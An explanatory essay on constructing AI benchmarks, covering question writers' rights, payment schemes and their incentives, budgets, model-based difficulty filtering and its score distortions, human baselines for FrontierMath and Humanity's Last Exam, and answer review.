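Humanity's Last Exam required each question to be the writer's own work, and neither the question nor the answer could be publicly available. Writers could reuse questions from exams they had set, if the public had no access to them. This is convenient for professors but carries some risk, because anyone who sat the exam may have posted the question online.

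A writer may transfer the rights to a question to the organiser or funder, or keep them and permit a particular use. OpenAI owns the FrontierMath problems that it first commissioned, whereas PortexAI published all the COMPOSITE-STEM tasks with the contributors' permission. The terms matter most to researchers who base a question on unpublished work. Copyright protects the wording of a problem and not the theorem behind it, but a promise of secrecy could delay a paper that would reveal the answer. At the Berkeley symposium, the non-disclosure agreement covered only information about the problems.

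Professionals who base tasks on their real work, as in GDPval, may also lack the right to share the material. A former employer may own the spreadsheet that inspired a task, and a client may have a right to confidentiality. Patwardhan and colleagues removed details that could identify the writers from the published tasks and excluded tasks that need access to personal data. Neither step settles what a writer's old employment contract allows, so an organiser should raise the matter before the work starts.

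Writers should also know who is paying and who will see the answers. The symposium's website disclosed OpenAI's funding and access. Some writers of earlier problems had learned of both only after they had finished. Writers may also care whether their questions will be public. The Center for AI Safety said in its call that writers could still receive prizes and co-authorship for questions it kept private. Co-authorship was optional, and many contributors chose to stay anonymous.

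Students are less able to refuse because the person asking may also mark their work. *Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* advises teachers to protect students' privacy and not to use benchmark results to measure a student's ability. It also thanks 101 student contributors by name. A teacher who runs such a course should say at the start whether students can withhold their names or questions from the published benchmark without affecting their marks.

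## Paying for questions

An organiser can pay experts for their time, for each question that survives review, or only for the questions that turn out best. The choice determines who bears the cost of a rejected question and affects what kind of question the expert tries to write. Organisers often combine these schemes.

| Scheme | What earns the writer more | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | Working longer | Slow work, and the organiser pays for rejected questions too |
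| Flat fee per accepted item | Getting more items accepted | Hasty items that are just good enough to pass |
| Fee graded by quality | Higher ratings from the organiser | Writing to suit the grader's taste |
| Prize for the best items | Beating other writers | Most work earns nothing, which puts off people who need the income |
| Bounty for items a model fails | Wrong answers from the model | Obscure or faulty items |
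| Bonus tied to reviewers' results | Items that reviewers answer as the writer did and find clear | High cost, since each item needs several capable reviewers |
| Co-authorship | Getting at least one item accepted | Little appeal outside research |

In an invented example, an organiser pays $500 for each accepted item. A careful item takes ten hours and has an 80% chance of acceptance, so it earns the writer an average of $40 an hour. A hasty item takes four hours and has a 40% chance, so it earns $50 an hour. Hasty writing pays better unless reviewers accept fewer than 32% of the hasty items, so a flat fee buys good questions only if the reviewers are strict.

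### Hourly rates at data vendors

Data vendors usually advertise an hourly rate to experts. Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) reports that platforms such as Mercor recruit specialised professionals for $100 an hour or more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites higher rates from Bloomberg: up to $400 for civil rights attorneys, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers.

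Typical rates are lower. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which the job board compiles from vendors' own listings, gives a median of $90 an hour on 4 December 2026 for mathematics and science roles open to US residents. Rates vary widely between vendors; in law, medicine and finance, the median was $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. Part of that gap presumably comes from comparing different jobs, since the category is broad enough to include both surgeons and bookkeepers.

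Much of this work produces training data, and advertisements do not always distinguish it from testing. Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offers $50 to $60 an hour for writing research questions, answers and evaluation materials. According to the listing, the work will help benchmark AI models and the materials will also train them. Another Mercor listing, *Geophysics Expert* on AITraining.jobs, is clearly for test-writing. It offers $80 to $90 an hour to design and review benchmarks based on real mineral exploration data. That is close to the median for mathematics and science, but one listing is weak evidence that test-writing pays the same as other expert work.

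Hourly pay helps quality because writers lose no money by scrapping a question after finding a mistake in it. They still have a reason to look productive, though, because vendors' contracts are insecure. Mercor, for example, hires its generalists as independent contractors and may end a project early depending on performance.

### Prizes and authorship

Humanity's Last Exam offered its writers prizes instead of a wage. The organisers promised $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, so half of the $500,000 pool was for just 50 questions. Spread over the questions at each stage, the pool comes to

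- $500,000 / 70,000 attempts at the model filter = about $7 each;
- $500,000 / 13,000 questions that passed it = about $38 each;
- $500,000 / 2,500 final public questions = $200 each.

At the 2026 median rate of $90 an hour, $38 would pay for about 25 minutes of an expert's time and $200 for a little over two hours. The organisers could hardly have hired experts to write research-level questions for those amounts.

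No writer was paid the average, however. There were only 550 prizes, so at least 1,950 of the 2,500 public questions (78%) earned no money. Most writers almost certainly got nothing, counting those whose questions all failed the filter or the review.

Writers could not know exactly what would win. In its call for questions, the Center for AI Safety said only that prizes might depend on a question's quality or its novelty compared with other submissions, and that the judges' decisions were final. A prize for novelty gives writers a reason not to submit many versions of the same idea.

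The offer of authorship, by contrast, rewarded volume. One accepted question was enough for co-authorship of the paper, and the organisers promised in their call to list writers higher the more of their questions were accepted. Offering authorship also costs the organisers almost nothing, however many people qualify. A publication matters far more to a doctoral student looking for a job than to a practising lawyer, which may be one more reason why the exam leans towards academic subjects.

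### What FrontierMath's writers earned

Epoch AI paid between $300 and $1,000 per problem, depending on quality, according to a forum post that summarises its job advertisements. Full-time contributors also received a base of $2,000 a month for an expected two to four months. At $90 an hour, the fee alone would cover between three and eleven hours of work.

Two sources give very different figures for Tier 4 payments. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* reports a reward of $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve. Asok, writing about the Berkeley symposium, says participants received a $1,500 stipend and had their travel and lodging covered.

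The $7,500 was probably the fee for a successful Tier 4 problem, and the $1,500 was probably for attending the symposium. The magazine mentions the $7,500 while describing Tier 4 as a whole, before it discusses the symposium, and Epoch AI was already offering money for Tier 4 problems before it planned the event. Epoch AI also called the symposium the "capstone" of a longer project, and its judges assessed problems written before the event as well as for it. If so, a participant whose problem the model failed to solve could have earned $9,000. This is an inference, since neither account mentions the other's figure.

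If it is right, the ten problems the group found over the weekend cost $75,000 in rewards and another $45,000 in stipends for thirty people. The judges also gave an award for the best problem, based on originality, depth and how long they expected AI to be unable to solve it.

Unlike that last criterion, a bounty only rewards difficulty for one particular model at one particular time. Claude Fable scored 90% on Tier 4, so most of the problems that were hard enough to earn a reward in 2025 were no longer hard for the best model a year later.

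Comments that Asok links to suggest why the money failed to attract some mathematicians. By this account, pure mathematicians want to advance understanding, while researchers in industry have to produce work that supports their employer. An interesting meeting with colleagues may attract pure mathematicians more than a higher fee would.

### Paying by the length of the task

METR, an organisation that tests AI agents for dangerous abilities, paid outside writers more for tasks that would take a person longer. It needed tasks of very different lengths, and a flat fee would have brought in mostly short ones.

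METR set out its earlier terms in *Bounty: Diverse hard tasks for LLM agents*. An idea that METR developed further earned a 10% chance of $200, and a detailed specification earned $200. For a finished task, METR paid three times the cost of having a person do it, plus a bonus for qualities such as relevance to its concerns and ease of setup. A task that would take a software engineer ten hours at $100 an hour had a base price of $3,000, or $4,500 with a 50% bonus. METR later simplified this to $300 per hour a professional would need. It had paid out more than $100,000 when it closed the scheme to new submissions in November 2024.

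One puzzle writer who replied to the announcement would not sell an unreleased game, because METR's rule against publication meant that people would never play it. He offered to consider writing new games instead. A fee for a secret question has to compensate the writer for losing an audience as well as for the time spent writing.

Paying by task length also gives writers a reason to exaggerate it. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes this incentive in one task from HCAST, METR's collection of software tasks. The writer had to recruit a playtester, and both earned more if the playtester reported more hours. None of the professionals METR hired completed the task, so its official length was based mainly on the playtester's hours. The contributor insists that both were honest, but notes that METR's data lists 18 hours for the easy version of the task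 and 10 for the hard one.

The contributor then repeated METR's analysis without the tasks whose length was only an estimate, and the main trend hardly changed. This is possibly because most of those tasks were too hard for any AI model to solve, so errors in their length made little difference. If so, the errors would matter more once models began to solve the longest tasks.

### What human test-takers earn

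Some organisers also pay people to take the test, which gives them a human baseline to compare with the models. METR's *Contractor Software Engineers* offered $100 an hour, plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour, to engineers who could work at least 16 hours. An engineer who worked the minimum 16 hours would earn $1,600, or $4,000 with the full bonus.

METR paid people bonuses for completing a task and for completing it faster than others. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) used 286 successful attempts out of about 460. One of the paper's authors, replying to the HCAST contributor, said that METR had spent over $150,000 on baselines. If all of that money went on these attempts, METR spent an average of at least $520 per successful attempt.

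The payment rules can also affect the measurement. The contributor points out that test-takers had an incentive to drop tasks they were stuck on, and that METR usually stopped them after about eight hours. Only successful attempts count towards a task's official length. A task that takes people 1 to 100 hours could therefore look about as long as one that takes 1 to 10, because only the quick finishers would appear in the data.

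Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* guaranteed much less money. In March 2025, participants received $150 for four and a half hours, or about $33 an hour, and the top performers shared another $10,000. A prize pool encourages strong contestants to try hard, but someone who falls behind early has little reason to persist, so a low human score could partly reflect low effort.

### Paying the reviewers

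Reviewers' pay matters as much as writers' pay, because nearly every scheme for paying writers relies on someone else to reject bad questions. Phan and colleagues recruited reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam through Outlier, Scale AI's platform for paid expert work, and trained them. The contest rules excluded Scale AI's current contractors from the prizes, which presumably kept most reviewers from competing with the writers whose questions they judged.

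Review on that scale is expensive. Each of the 13,000 questions that passed the filter received one to three reviews in the first round, for a total of 13,000 to 39,000. If a review took half an hour and reviewers earned $50 an hour (both figures are invented), the round would have cost $325,000 to $975,000, and it could easily have cost more than the prizes.

Paying reviewers a fixed sum per item gives them a reason to hurry, and approving an item is usually quicker than finding out what is wrong with it. An hourly wage avoids this only if the organiser allows enough hours, because a reviewer cannot rework a problem in thirty minutes if it took its author two days.

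The problem is worse if the reviewer gains when the item is accepted. METR required each writer to have someone else check the task by working through it, and one person replied to its announcement offering to do this for a share of the bounty. A reviewer paid that way loses money by finding a serious fault. The simplest remedy is for the organiser to choose the reviewers and pay them the same whether they approve or reject the item.

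Reviewers' findings can also determine what the writer earns. The clearest example is *QuALITY* (2021), a test of reading comprehension on long passages. Its writers earned $12.50 per passage and an extra $1.20 for every question that met three conditions:

1. Most of the people who checked the question chose the writer's answer.
2. Most of them rated it answerable and unambiguous.
3. Most of the people who had to answer in a hurry got it wrong.

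A question with a wrong answer key would normally fail the first condition, and an easy question would fail the third. Writers received the bonus on an average of 4.2 questions per passage, which brought their pay to $17.54. They also received detailed feedback, and the organisers warned writers whose questions could too often be answered from only a few paragraphs of the passage.

*QuALITY* could afford several checkers per question because any careful reader could check one. The writing cost only $2.10 per question after the freelance platform's fees. For a research-level mathematics problem, only a few people in the world may be able to check the answer independently, and each may need days.

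Organisers can also pay people who find errors in the questions after publication. Humanity's Last Exam ran a bounty programme of this kind until 21 March 2025. Organisers pay only for errors that are found, but the method works best for public questions because outsiders cannot check secret ones.

### An illustrative budget

The following budget is for a hypothetical benchmark of 300 difficult science questions. It assumes that every expert earns $90 an hour and that reviewers accept three quarters of the drafts, so the organiser must pay for 400 drafts.

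| Item of cost | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 400 drafts, 8 hours each | $288,000 |
| Review | 400 drafts, 2 reviewers, 2 hours each | $144,000 |
| Second review | 60 accepted items, 6 hours each | $32,400 |
| Management | A lead and a coordinator for nine months | $210,000 |
| Total | | $674,400 |

This comes to about $2,250 per finished question, and the writer receives less than half of that. The second review rechecks a sample of accepted questions to estimate how many are faulty. Rechecking all 300 would raise the total to $804,000.

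The experts' time accounts for 69% of the cost, so the total depends heavily on their field. If the 5,160 hours of expert work in the budget were paid at $400 an hour, the top rate advertised for lawyers, the same benchmark would cost about $2.3 million. Epoch AI likewise says its main cost for FrontierMath: Open Problems is paying mathematicians.

The budget leaves out the cost of running the AI models and repairing items after release. If 42% of the 300 items needed attention, the same share as in FrontierMath, and each repair took five hours, repairs would add $56,700.

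The only overall figure for the cost of FrontierMath is an outside estimate of $400,000 to $2 million, posted on an internet forum. The person who made it had no access to Epoch AI's accounts and worked from the job advertisements. The low figure is the sum of about $100,000 for a project lead and 1,000 problems at $300 each. The high figure covers 1,000 problems at $1,000 each and sixty full-time contractors for three months, plus 50% for overheads.

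FrontierMath's first three tiers had only 300 problems, however. With that number and the other assumptions unchanged, the range becomes

- low: $100,000 + 300 × $300 = $190,000;
- high: ($100,000 + 300 × $1,000 + $360,000) × 1.5 = $1.14 million.

The illustrative budget falls inside both ranges, but this is only mildly reassuring because both rest on guesses. The estimate also leaves out Tier 4. If all 50 original Tier 4 problems cost the reported $7,500 each, the total was $375,000, more than the other 300 problems would have cost at $1,000 each.

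### Do bounties for defeating a model spoil the questions?

Critics worry that paying writers when a model fails will lead them to produce obscure or faulty questions. The worry is reasonable because a model can "fail" when a question requires reasoning it cannot do, but also when the question asks for a fact that hardly anyone has written down or when the reference answer is wrong.

Faulty questions have an advantage even when every writer is honest. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 drafts have a wrong reference answer. A model will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer, so say that 95% of these drafts pass the model filter. Of the 950 sound drafts, suppose that 15% are hard enough to pass. The share of faulty items among those that pass is then

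47.5 / (47.5 + 142.5) = 25%.

The filter has raised the error rate from 5% to 25%. In this invented example, 19% of drafts pass, which is close to the 13,000 out of 70,000 for Humanity's Last Exam. The error rate would rise by the same amount if the writers earned an hourly wage.

A bounty makes matters worse by discouraging writers from looking for their own mistakes. When a strong model disagrees with the reference answer, the writer has good reason to check the answer again, but also becomes entitled to the money. The bounty also rewards persistence. If a model solves a type of problem 80% of the time, a writer who submits five variants has a 67% chance that it will fail at least one.

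Some evidence supports the worry about obscurity. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam told writers to avoid trick questions, but Phan and colleagues say the questions typically need graduate-level expertise or test highly specific knowledge, such as "precise historical details, trivia, local customs". After the first release, the organisers looked for questions that a model got wrong on its own but right with a search engine, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online. Those questions had tested whether a model remembered a fact. But Humanity's Last Exam did not pay a bounty for defeating the models. Doing so only made a question eligible, and the prizes depended on the judges' view of its quality or novelty.

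The symposium is closer to a pure case, and Asok's account of it gives evidence on both sides. Participants noticed that a model could respond differently to the same problem in algebraic geometry when they restated it in the language of commutative rings, which hardly troubles a human specialist. They also found that models could not draw and manipulate simple pictures such as knot diagrams. Somebody who only wanted the reward could exploit either weakness. But watching the models also improved some problems, because participants could see when a model had reached the right answer by solving a much simpler related problem, and could then remove the shortcut.

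Evidence about faulty items is harder to interpret. When Epoch AI revised FrontierMath, it removed seven of the 50 Tier 4 problems and five of the other 300, according to systems-analysis.ru. The higher removal rate in Tier 4 could be because a large bounty attracted unsound problems, or because research-level problems are harder to get right.

Waters and colleagues report in their COMPOSITE-STEM paper that they saw no evidence of distorted incentives among their contributors, and that much of the motivation seemed to be scientific curiosity about how well AI understands specialised fields. This is believable for a group of 20 people with whom the organisers spoke at length, but it is the organisers' own impression, and they acknowledge that the benchmark had no full external audit. Curious contributors can also make honest mistakes, which the filter concentrates regardless of motive.

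The case against bounties is strong in theory but only moderately supported in practice. None of these examples compares the same writers under two payment schemes, and none shows anyone knowingly submitting a bad question for money. An organiser can reduce the risk by paying the bounty only after independent reviewers have reached the same answer, as *QuALITY* did with its bonus. In the example above, reviewers who caught 80% of the faulty items and rejected no sound ones would cut the error rate from 25% to about 6% and remove most of the expected reward for submitting a faulty item. Whether reviewers can catch that many depends on how much time the organiser pays for. The two hours per reviewer in the illustrative budget may be too little for a problem that took its author eight hours.

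## Testing whether a question is hard enough

An organiser can test how hard a question is by asking the writer, asking reviewers, timing other experts as they answer it, watching capable outsiders try it with a search engine, or running it on AI models. Human attempts are expensive. Opinions and model runs are cheap, and model runs also measure difficulty for AI directly, which is why so many organisers use models to filter questions. But this filtering affects what the scores mean, and can give two equally good models very different scores.

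### Estimates and ratings

Writers and organisers often express a question's difficulty as the time a specialist would need to answer it. Epoch AI says a typical FrontierMath problem would take a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest would take several days. Such estimates can be unreliable because someone who already knows the solution cannot easily imagine not knowing it.

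*APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of consulting, banking and law tasks, provides a rare check on writers' estimates of how long their tasks take. Experts who had neither written nor reviewed the tasks did 96 of them from scratch, averaging 1.37 hours. The writers had estimated an average of 1.70 hours for the same tasks, which was 24% too high. (The paper reports 33% because it compares the 1.37 hours with the average estimate for the whole benchmark, 1.82 hours.) The average error is fairly small, but estimates for single tasks may be much further off. These were also familiar kinds of work, and a mathematician has less to go on when judging a new research problem.

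Reviewers' ratings let an organiser compare questions from different writers on one scale. FrontierMath's tiers are ratings of this kind, and they give some indication of how hard a problem is for AI. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that models solved more of the problems in the lower tiers.

For single questions, however, human difficulty can be a poor guide to which ones a model will get wrong. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* compared experts and language models on 200 test cases that involved telling a real research abstract from an altered one. The correlation between how hard the cases were for experts and for a model averaged only 0.15, where 1 means the same order of difficulty and 0 means no relation. *Assessment of LLMs on basic bioinformatics tasks requiring multi-step reasoning*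 found a clearer link at the extremes. GPT-5.2 solved all 20 of the questions people found easiest and 13 of the 20 they found hardest. People's ratings seem to separate very easy questions from very hard ones, but they are much less useful for ordering the questions in between.

### Watching people try

A timed attempt by a second expert shows whether anyone other than the writer can solve the question, and roughly how long it takes. An attempt by a capable outsider with web access shows whether the question needs expertise at all. Ideally, the expert succeeds and the outsider fails. If both fail, the organiser cannot tell whether the question is very hard or faulty.

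*K-BrowseComp* (2026), a test of AI agents that search the web for facts about Korea, shows that a question's difficulty can differ between people and models. Its makers gave 60 questions to native Korean speakers, one person to a question, with 30 minutes, any search engine and no AI assistants. They answered 15% correctly, while GPT-5.5 answered 43% of the same questions correctly. Half of the sample came from a set that the makers had tuned to make models fail. People got eight of those 30 right, and one of the other 30. The sample is too small to say how large that difference is, but the result fits the idea that a question chosen to defeat a model need not be especially hard for a person.

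### The filter in Humanity's Last Exam

A writer for Humanity's Last Exam typed a question and its answer into the organisers' website, which sent the question to several of the best models of the time. According to Phan and colleagues, questions with a picture went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Text-only questions went to those four models plus o1-mini and o1-preview. GPT-4o then compared each response with the writer's answer.

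A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could pass if only one model got it right, because that model might have guessed. Out of over 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions passed, and 2,500 of those reached the public set. An attempt could be a revised question, because a writer could alter one that a model had solved and try again.

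On the finished exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. These models were used to filter the questions, so they would have scored almost nothing if the filter had worked perfectly.

The main reason is that a model does not always give the same answer to the same question, so it may fail one on the day of the filter and solve it a month later without having changed. Multiple-choice questions add to this because a model can guess correctly the second time, and because the rule let through questions that one model had already answered correctly. The public set has about 600 multiple-choice questions. If one of six models had solved each question, the models would average 100 correct answers from this group, or 4% of the exam. This is an upper limit, but it is not small compared with scores of 3% to 8%.

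The organisers decided against rerunning the models and removing any questions the models then solved. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* describes such questions as "a natural component" of the exam.

### Why scores rise without any progress

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. A model attempts 1,000 items. It has a 90% chance of solving each of 300 items, a 50% chance on another 300 and a 5% chance on the remaining 400. Its average score is

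(270 + 150 + 20) / 1,000 = 44%.

The organiser runs the model once, keeps only the items it fails, and later runs the same model again on those.

| Chance of solving each item | Items at the start | Items failed once and kept | Solved on a fresh run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 300 | 30 | 27 |
| 50% | 300 | 150 | 75 |
| 5% | 400 | 380 | 19 |
| Total | 1,000 | 560 | 121 |

On the fresh run, the model solves 121 of 560 items, or about 22%. It scores 22% and not 44% because the surviving items are harder for it than the original set. Items it has almost no chance of solving now make up 68% of the set, up from 40%. The rise from 0% on the filter run to 22% on the fresh run is due only to chance, since the filter kept 180 items that the model can solve at least half the time but happened to miss.

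Suppose a second model is equally good overall, but a question's difficulty for the first model doesn't predict its difficulty for the second. The 560 items are then no harder for the second model than the original 1,000, so it still scores 44%. A reader comparing the two scores would think the second model was twice as capable as the first.

A stricter filter reduces the rebound but makes the comparison between the two models worse. If the organiser keeps only the items the first model fails four times in a row, about 345 remain. On those items, the first model scores about 7% on a fifth run, while the second still scores 44%.

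Epoch AI's tests of GPT-5 give some idea of how big the rebound is in practice. Epoch AI ran the model 32 times on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath. GPT-5 solved 85 problems in a single run and 101 in at least one of two runs. If Epoch AI had used one run as a filter, 205 problems would have survived, and GPT-5 would have solved 16 of them, or 8%, on the next run. This is much less than the 22% in the example because GPT-5 is more consistent than the model there. Over all 32 runs, GPT-5 solved 134 problems, including 49 that a single run would have marked as too hard.

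Epoch AI then ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten problems that no model had ever solved, and it solved none. One failed run is thus weak evidence that a problem is beyond a model. Dozens of failed runs are good evidence, but few organisers pay for that many.

The same experiment suggests that two leading models would rarely have unrelated strengths. Epoch AI pooled its GPT-5 results with runs of many other models, sorted into six groups. Together, the models solved 165 of the 290 problems, and 140 of those were solved by at least two groups. In the invented example, a realistic competitor would therefore score between 22% and 44%.

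### Which comparisons the filter distorts

Low scores soon after a filtered benchmark comes out mainly show that the filter worked. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam call its low scores "partially by design". Comparing GPT-4o's 2.7% on this exam with scores above 90% on the older MMLU exaggerates how much harder the subject matter is, because nobody removed the MMLU questions that GPT-4o could answer.

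The first gains are also hard to interpret, because a newer model could score higher either by being more able or by having different weaknesses from the models in the filter. o3-mini scored 13.4% on the text-only questions, while o1 scored 8.0% on the full exam. Some of that gap may exist because the filter included o1 but not o3-mini. However, Grok 2 was not in the filter either and scored only 3.0%, which suggests that the questions were hard for most models of that generation, not just those in the filter.

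Score differences between models released after the exam are more convincing. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 7.8% and GPT-5 scored 25.3%. The questions had been filtered against older models from both companies, so the filtering is unlikely to explain most of the 17.5-point gap.

The most thorough measurement of these distortions used older and smaller models. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used each of 18 language models in turn to filter four existing tests. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal representation of each item, removed the items that most classifiers got right, and repeated this until few items qualified for removal. They then ranked all 18 models on the remaining items.

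Filtering with a stronger model made the tests harder for nearly every model. On one test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models had scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, where guessing would score about 33%. The scores were then so close that a few items could change a model's rank, and the ranking varied with the choice of filter. A model usually fell several places, and never rose, when it had been used to filter the test. Human annotators also agreed least on the items that survived filtering.

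Phang and colleagues also looked at questions that people had written to defeat a model, which is closer to how Humanity's Last Exam was made. In two rounds of one such test, most models scored about as well as guessing, but the model the writers had targeted scored clearly lower. Phang and colleagues had only two datasets of this kind and drew no strong conclusion. The models were also far weaker than today's, so the effects may differ in size for current models, although the underlying statistics do not depend on how capable the models are.

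A benchmark may also rank the same models whose answers were used to choose its questions. *ActuBench* (2026), a test of actuarial reasoning, keeps the 100 multiple-choice items on which the evaluated models had the lowest combined accuracy. If a model is added to the ranking later, its own failures will not have affected which items were kept.

Writers can also tailor questions to one model by rewriting them repeatedly. *EuroExec* (2026), a set of executive decision tasks, required writers to revise a question or its marking checklist until Claude Haiku 4.5 met no more than 60% of the checklist. This took about 30 attempts on average. The organisers averaged five runs each time, a sensible protection against a single unlucky answer. But after 30 attempts, a writer has probably learned a good deal about what Haiku 4.5 gets wrong. The labels "Easy", "Medium" and "Hard" come from the same test,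 so they describe how hard a question is for Haiku 4.5.

One remedy is to filter questions with models that will not be ranked. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, used five open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and kept only the questions that all five got wrong. It then ranked companies' proprietary models. This removes the most obvious unfairness, but a proprietary model that resembles one of the five will still do worse than an equally good one that doesn't.

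A less strict rule also helps. *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, kept questions for manual review if at most two of four models answered them correctly. That left 1,013 of 2,200 candidates, only 147 of which were missed by all four models. *ARCH-B* points out that a question every model misses may be ambiguous or invalid. Perhaps the most informative addition would be a random sample of unfiltered questions. If two models scored equally on that sample but very differently on the filtered questions, readers would know that the filter caused the gap.

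### Shortcuts that nobody knew about

A question may pass the filter and still have an easy route to the answer, which a later model will find. For example, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. Epoch AI's early analysis suggests that the model found a 2011 preprint and used it to skip much of the work the problem was meant to require. The problem's author had not known about the preprint.

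The model did not cheat, because Epoch AI allows web search on FrontierMath, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4* says explicitly that models may look up mathematics papers. Finding an obscure paper and seeing how it applies is also a large part of real research. But the case undermines the problem's difficulty rating. The author based the rating on the solution they had in mind, and the model apparently took a shorter one, so its correct answer is not evidence that it could have done the longer derivation.

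There is also evidence beyond that one problem that tools affect difficulty. In Epoch AI's pooled runs, ChatGPT Agent was the only system that could search the web, and it solved 14 problems that no other system solved. A question that models can't answer without web access may be much easier for a model that has it.

The options in a multiple-choice question can contain clues to the answer. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, studied 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's official examination for judges. One asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The right option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one wrong option changes "minor" to "various", which is not the wording of the law. Someone who knows the legal code could reject that option without reading the question.

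Ovcharov tested whether a model could find the right answer without the question by showing Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options, in eight random orders. It chose correctly 38% of the time, against 25% by chance. He then removed every item it got right in at least five of the eight attempts, which left 8,128. Haiku's score on these fell to 20%, below chance, so by that measure the options no longer gave away the answers. But GPT-5.6, which wasn't used in the filtering, still got 52% of them right from the options alone.

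The filter did catch items with a weakness that many models could exploit, since most models did much better blind on the items it rejected than on those it kept. But it caught only the shortcuts that Haiku could use. Not all stronger models can use more of them. Of the 18 other models that Ovcharov tested, only four kept a sizeable advantage over chance after he corrected for their tendency to favour certain answer positions.

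Any organiser of a multiple-choice test could easily hide the question and check whether a model can pick the right answer from the options alone. It is harder to guard against papers the question's writer doesn't know about. The organiser can ask a second specialist to search the literature, or read a model's working whenever it solves something unexpectedly. Reading the working only reveals a shortcut after a model has used it.

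### A human baseline for FrontierMath

In March 2025, Epoch AI held a competition to establish a human baseline for FrontierMath. About forty people took part, some of them strong undergraduates and others specialists who had a doctorate or were working towards one. They formed eight teams of four or five and had four and a half hours to attempt 23 problems. They could use the internet and write code but could not use generative AI. Each participant received $150, and the winners also received prizes.

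According to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, teams solved between 13% and 26% of the problems, with an average of 19%. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%, or five problems. Between them, the teams solved 35% of the problems, including all five that o4-mini solved.

The human score could therefore be 19% or 35%, depending on whether it refers to one team or to all eight together. The lower figure is a little unfair to people because no team had specialists in all four advanced subjects. The higher one gives people eight tries and the model only one. On the 23 problems, o4-mini and the average team differed by less than one problem, so the only safe conclusion is that they did about equally well.

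The time limit probably mattered more than the choice between those figures. A team of five had 22.5 person-hours, or about one per problem, while Epoch AI says a typical problem takes a specialist several hours. The competition measured what good mathematicians can do in a hurry, and people would probably gain more from extra time than o4-mini would, since it took 5 to 20 minutes per problem.

Epoch AI had also chosen the 23 problems to suit the people taking part, and 70% of them came from Tier 3, compared with 40% of the full benchmark. When Epoch AI reweighted the results to match the full benchmark, the average team's score rose to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. It concluded that the human baseline was probably between 30% and 50%.

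That range looks too high. The same reweighting gives o4-mini about 37%, but it scored 19% on the whole benchmark. Epoch AI suspects that the competition's easier problems were unusually easy for their tiers. If the reweighting inflates people's scores in the same proportion as o4-mini's, the average team would score about 15% on the full set and all the teams together about 27%. This correction is rough because people and models may not find the same problems easy. Either way, AI models have since passed the people in this competition. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1 to 3.

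### What "expert level" means without a baseline

Despite its faults, the competition provides a human score that readers can debate. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports no human score in its table of results, but it says that high accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam would demonstrate "expert-level performance" on questions of this kind, and that low scores reveal a marked gap between models and human experts.

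The claim is reasonable if "expert" means all the contributors together, since each question had at least one person who could presumably answer it. It makes little sense for any single expert. Imagine a chemist whose speciality covers 1% of the exam, who answers 80% of those questions and 2% of the rest. The chemist's score would be

0.01 × 80% + 0.99 × 2% = 2.8%,

about the same as GPT-4o's. These percentages are invented, but they show why a model can score far below 100% on the exam and still beat every individual who might sit it. A model that reaches 50% might be far better than any one person across the whole exam and worse than the right specialist on most of the questions it misses. The exam's score alone cannot settle this.

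The choice of people for a human baseline matters as much as having one. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. They would get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the models. Such a group would score close to zero on FrontierMath, so a model could be far above this "human level" and still well below a specialist. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, therefore asks developers to report the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. For an "expert" baseline, developers must also give participants' exact fields and their education or professional experience.

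*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose research experiments, comes closer to a fair comparison with specialists. It recruited 24 people with research experience in the subject of their task and paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field beforehand. At least two people attempted each task, with the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant as the models, but no AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The expert baseline for each task is the best human attempt, so a model that gets only one attempt is at a disadvantage, just as o4-mini was against the combined score of eight teams.

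## Checking the answers and finding the errors that remain

Reviewers usually check a batch with a higher share of faulty items than the writers' original drafts had, because a model filter lets through nearly every item with a wrong answer key. In the invented example about bounties, filtering raised that share from 5% to 25%.

### The chain of review

A full review has five stages:

1. First review: another expert reads the question, the answer and the worked solution, and comments on them.
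2. Revision: the writer responds to the comments.
3. Approval: the organiser or a senior reviewer accepts or rejects the item.
4. Second review: a fresh expert checks a random sample of the accepted items.
5. Error bounty: the organiser pays people who find faults after release.

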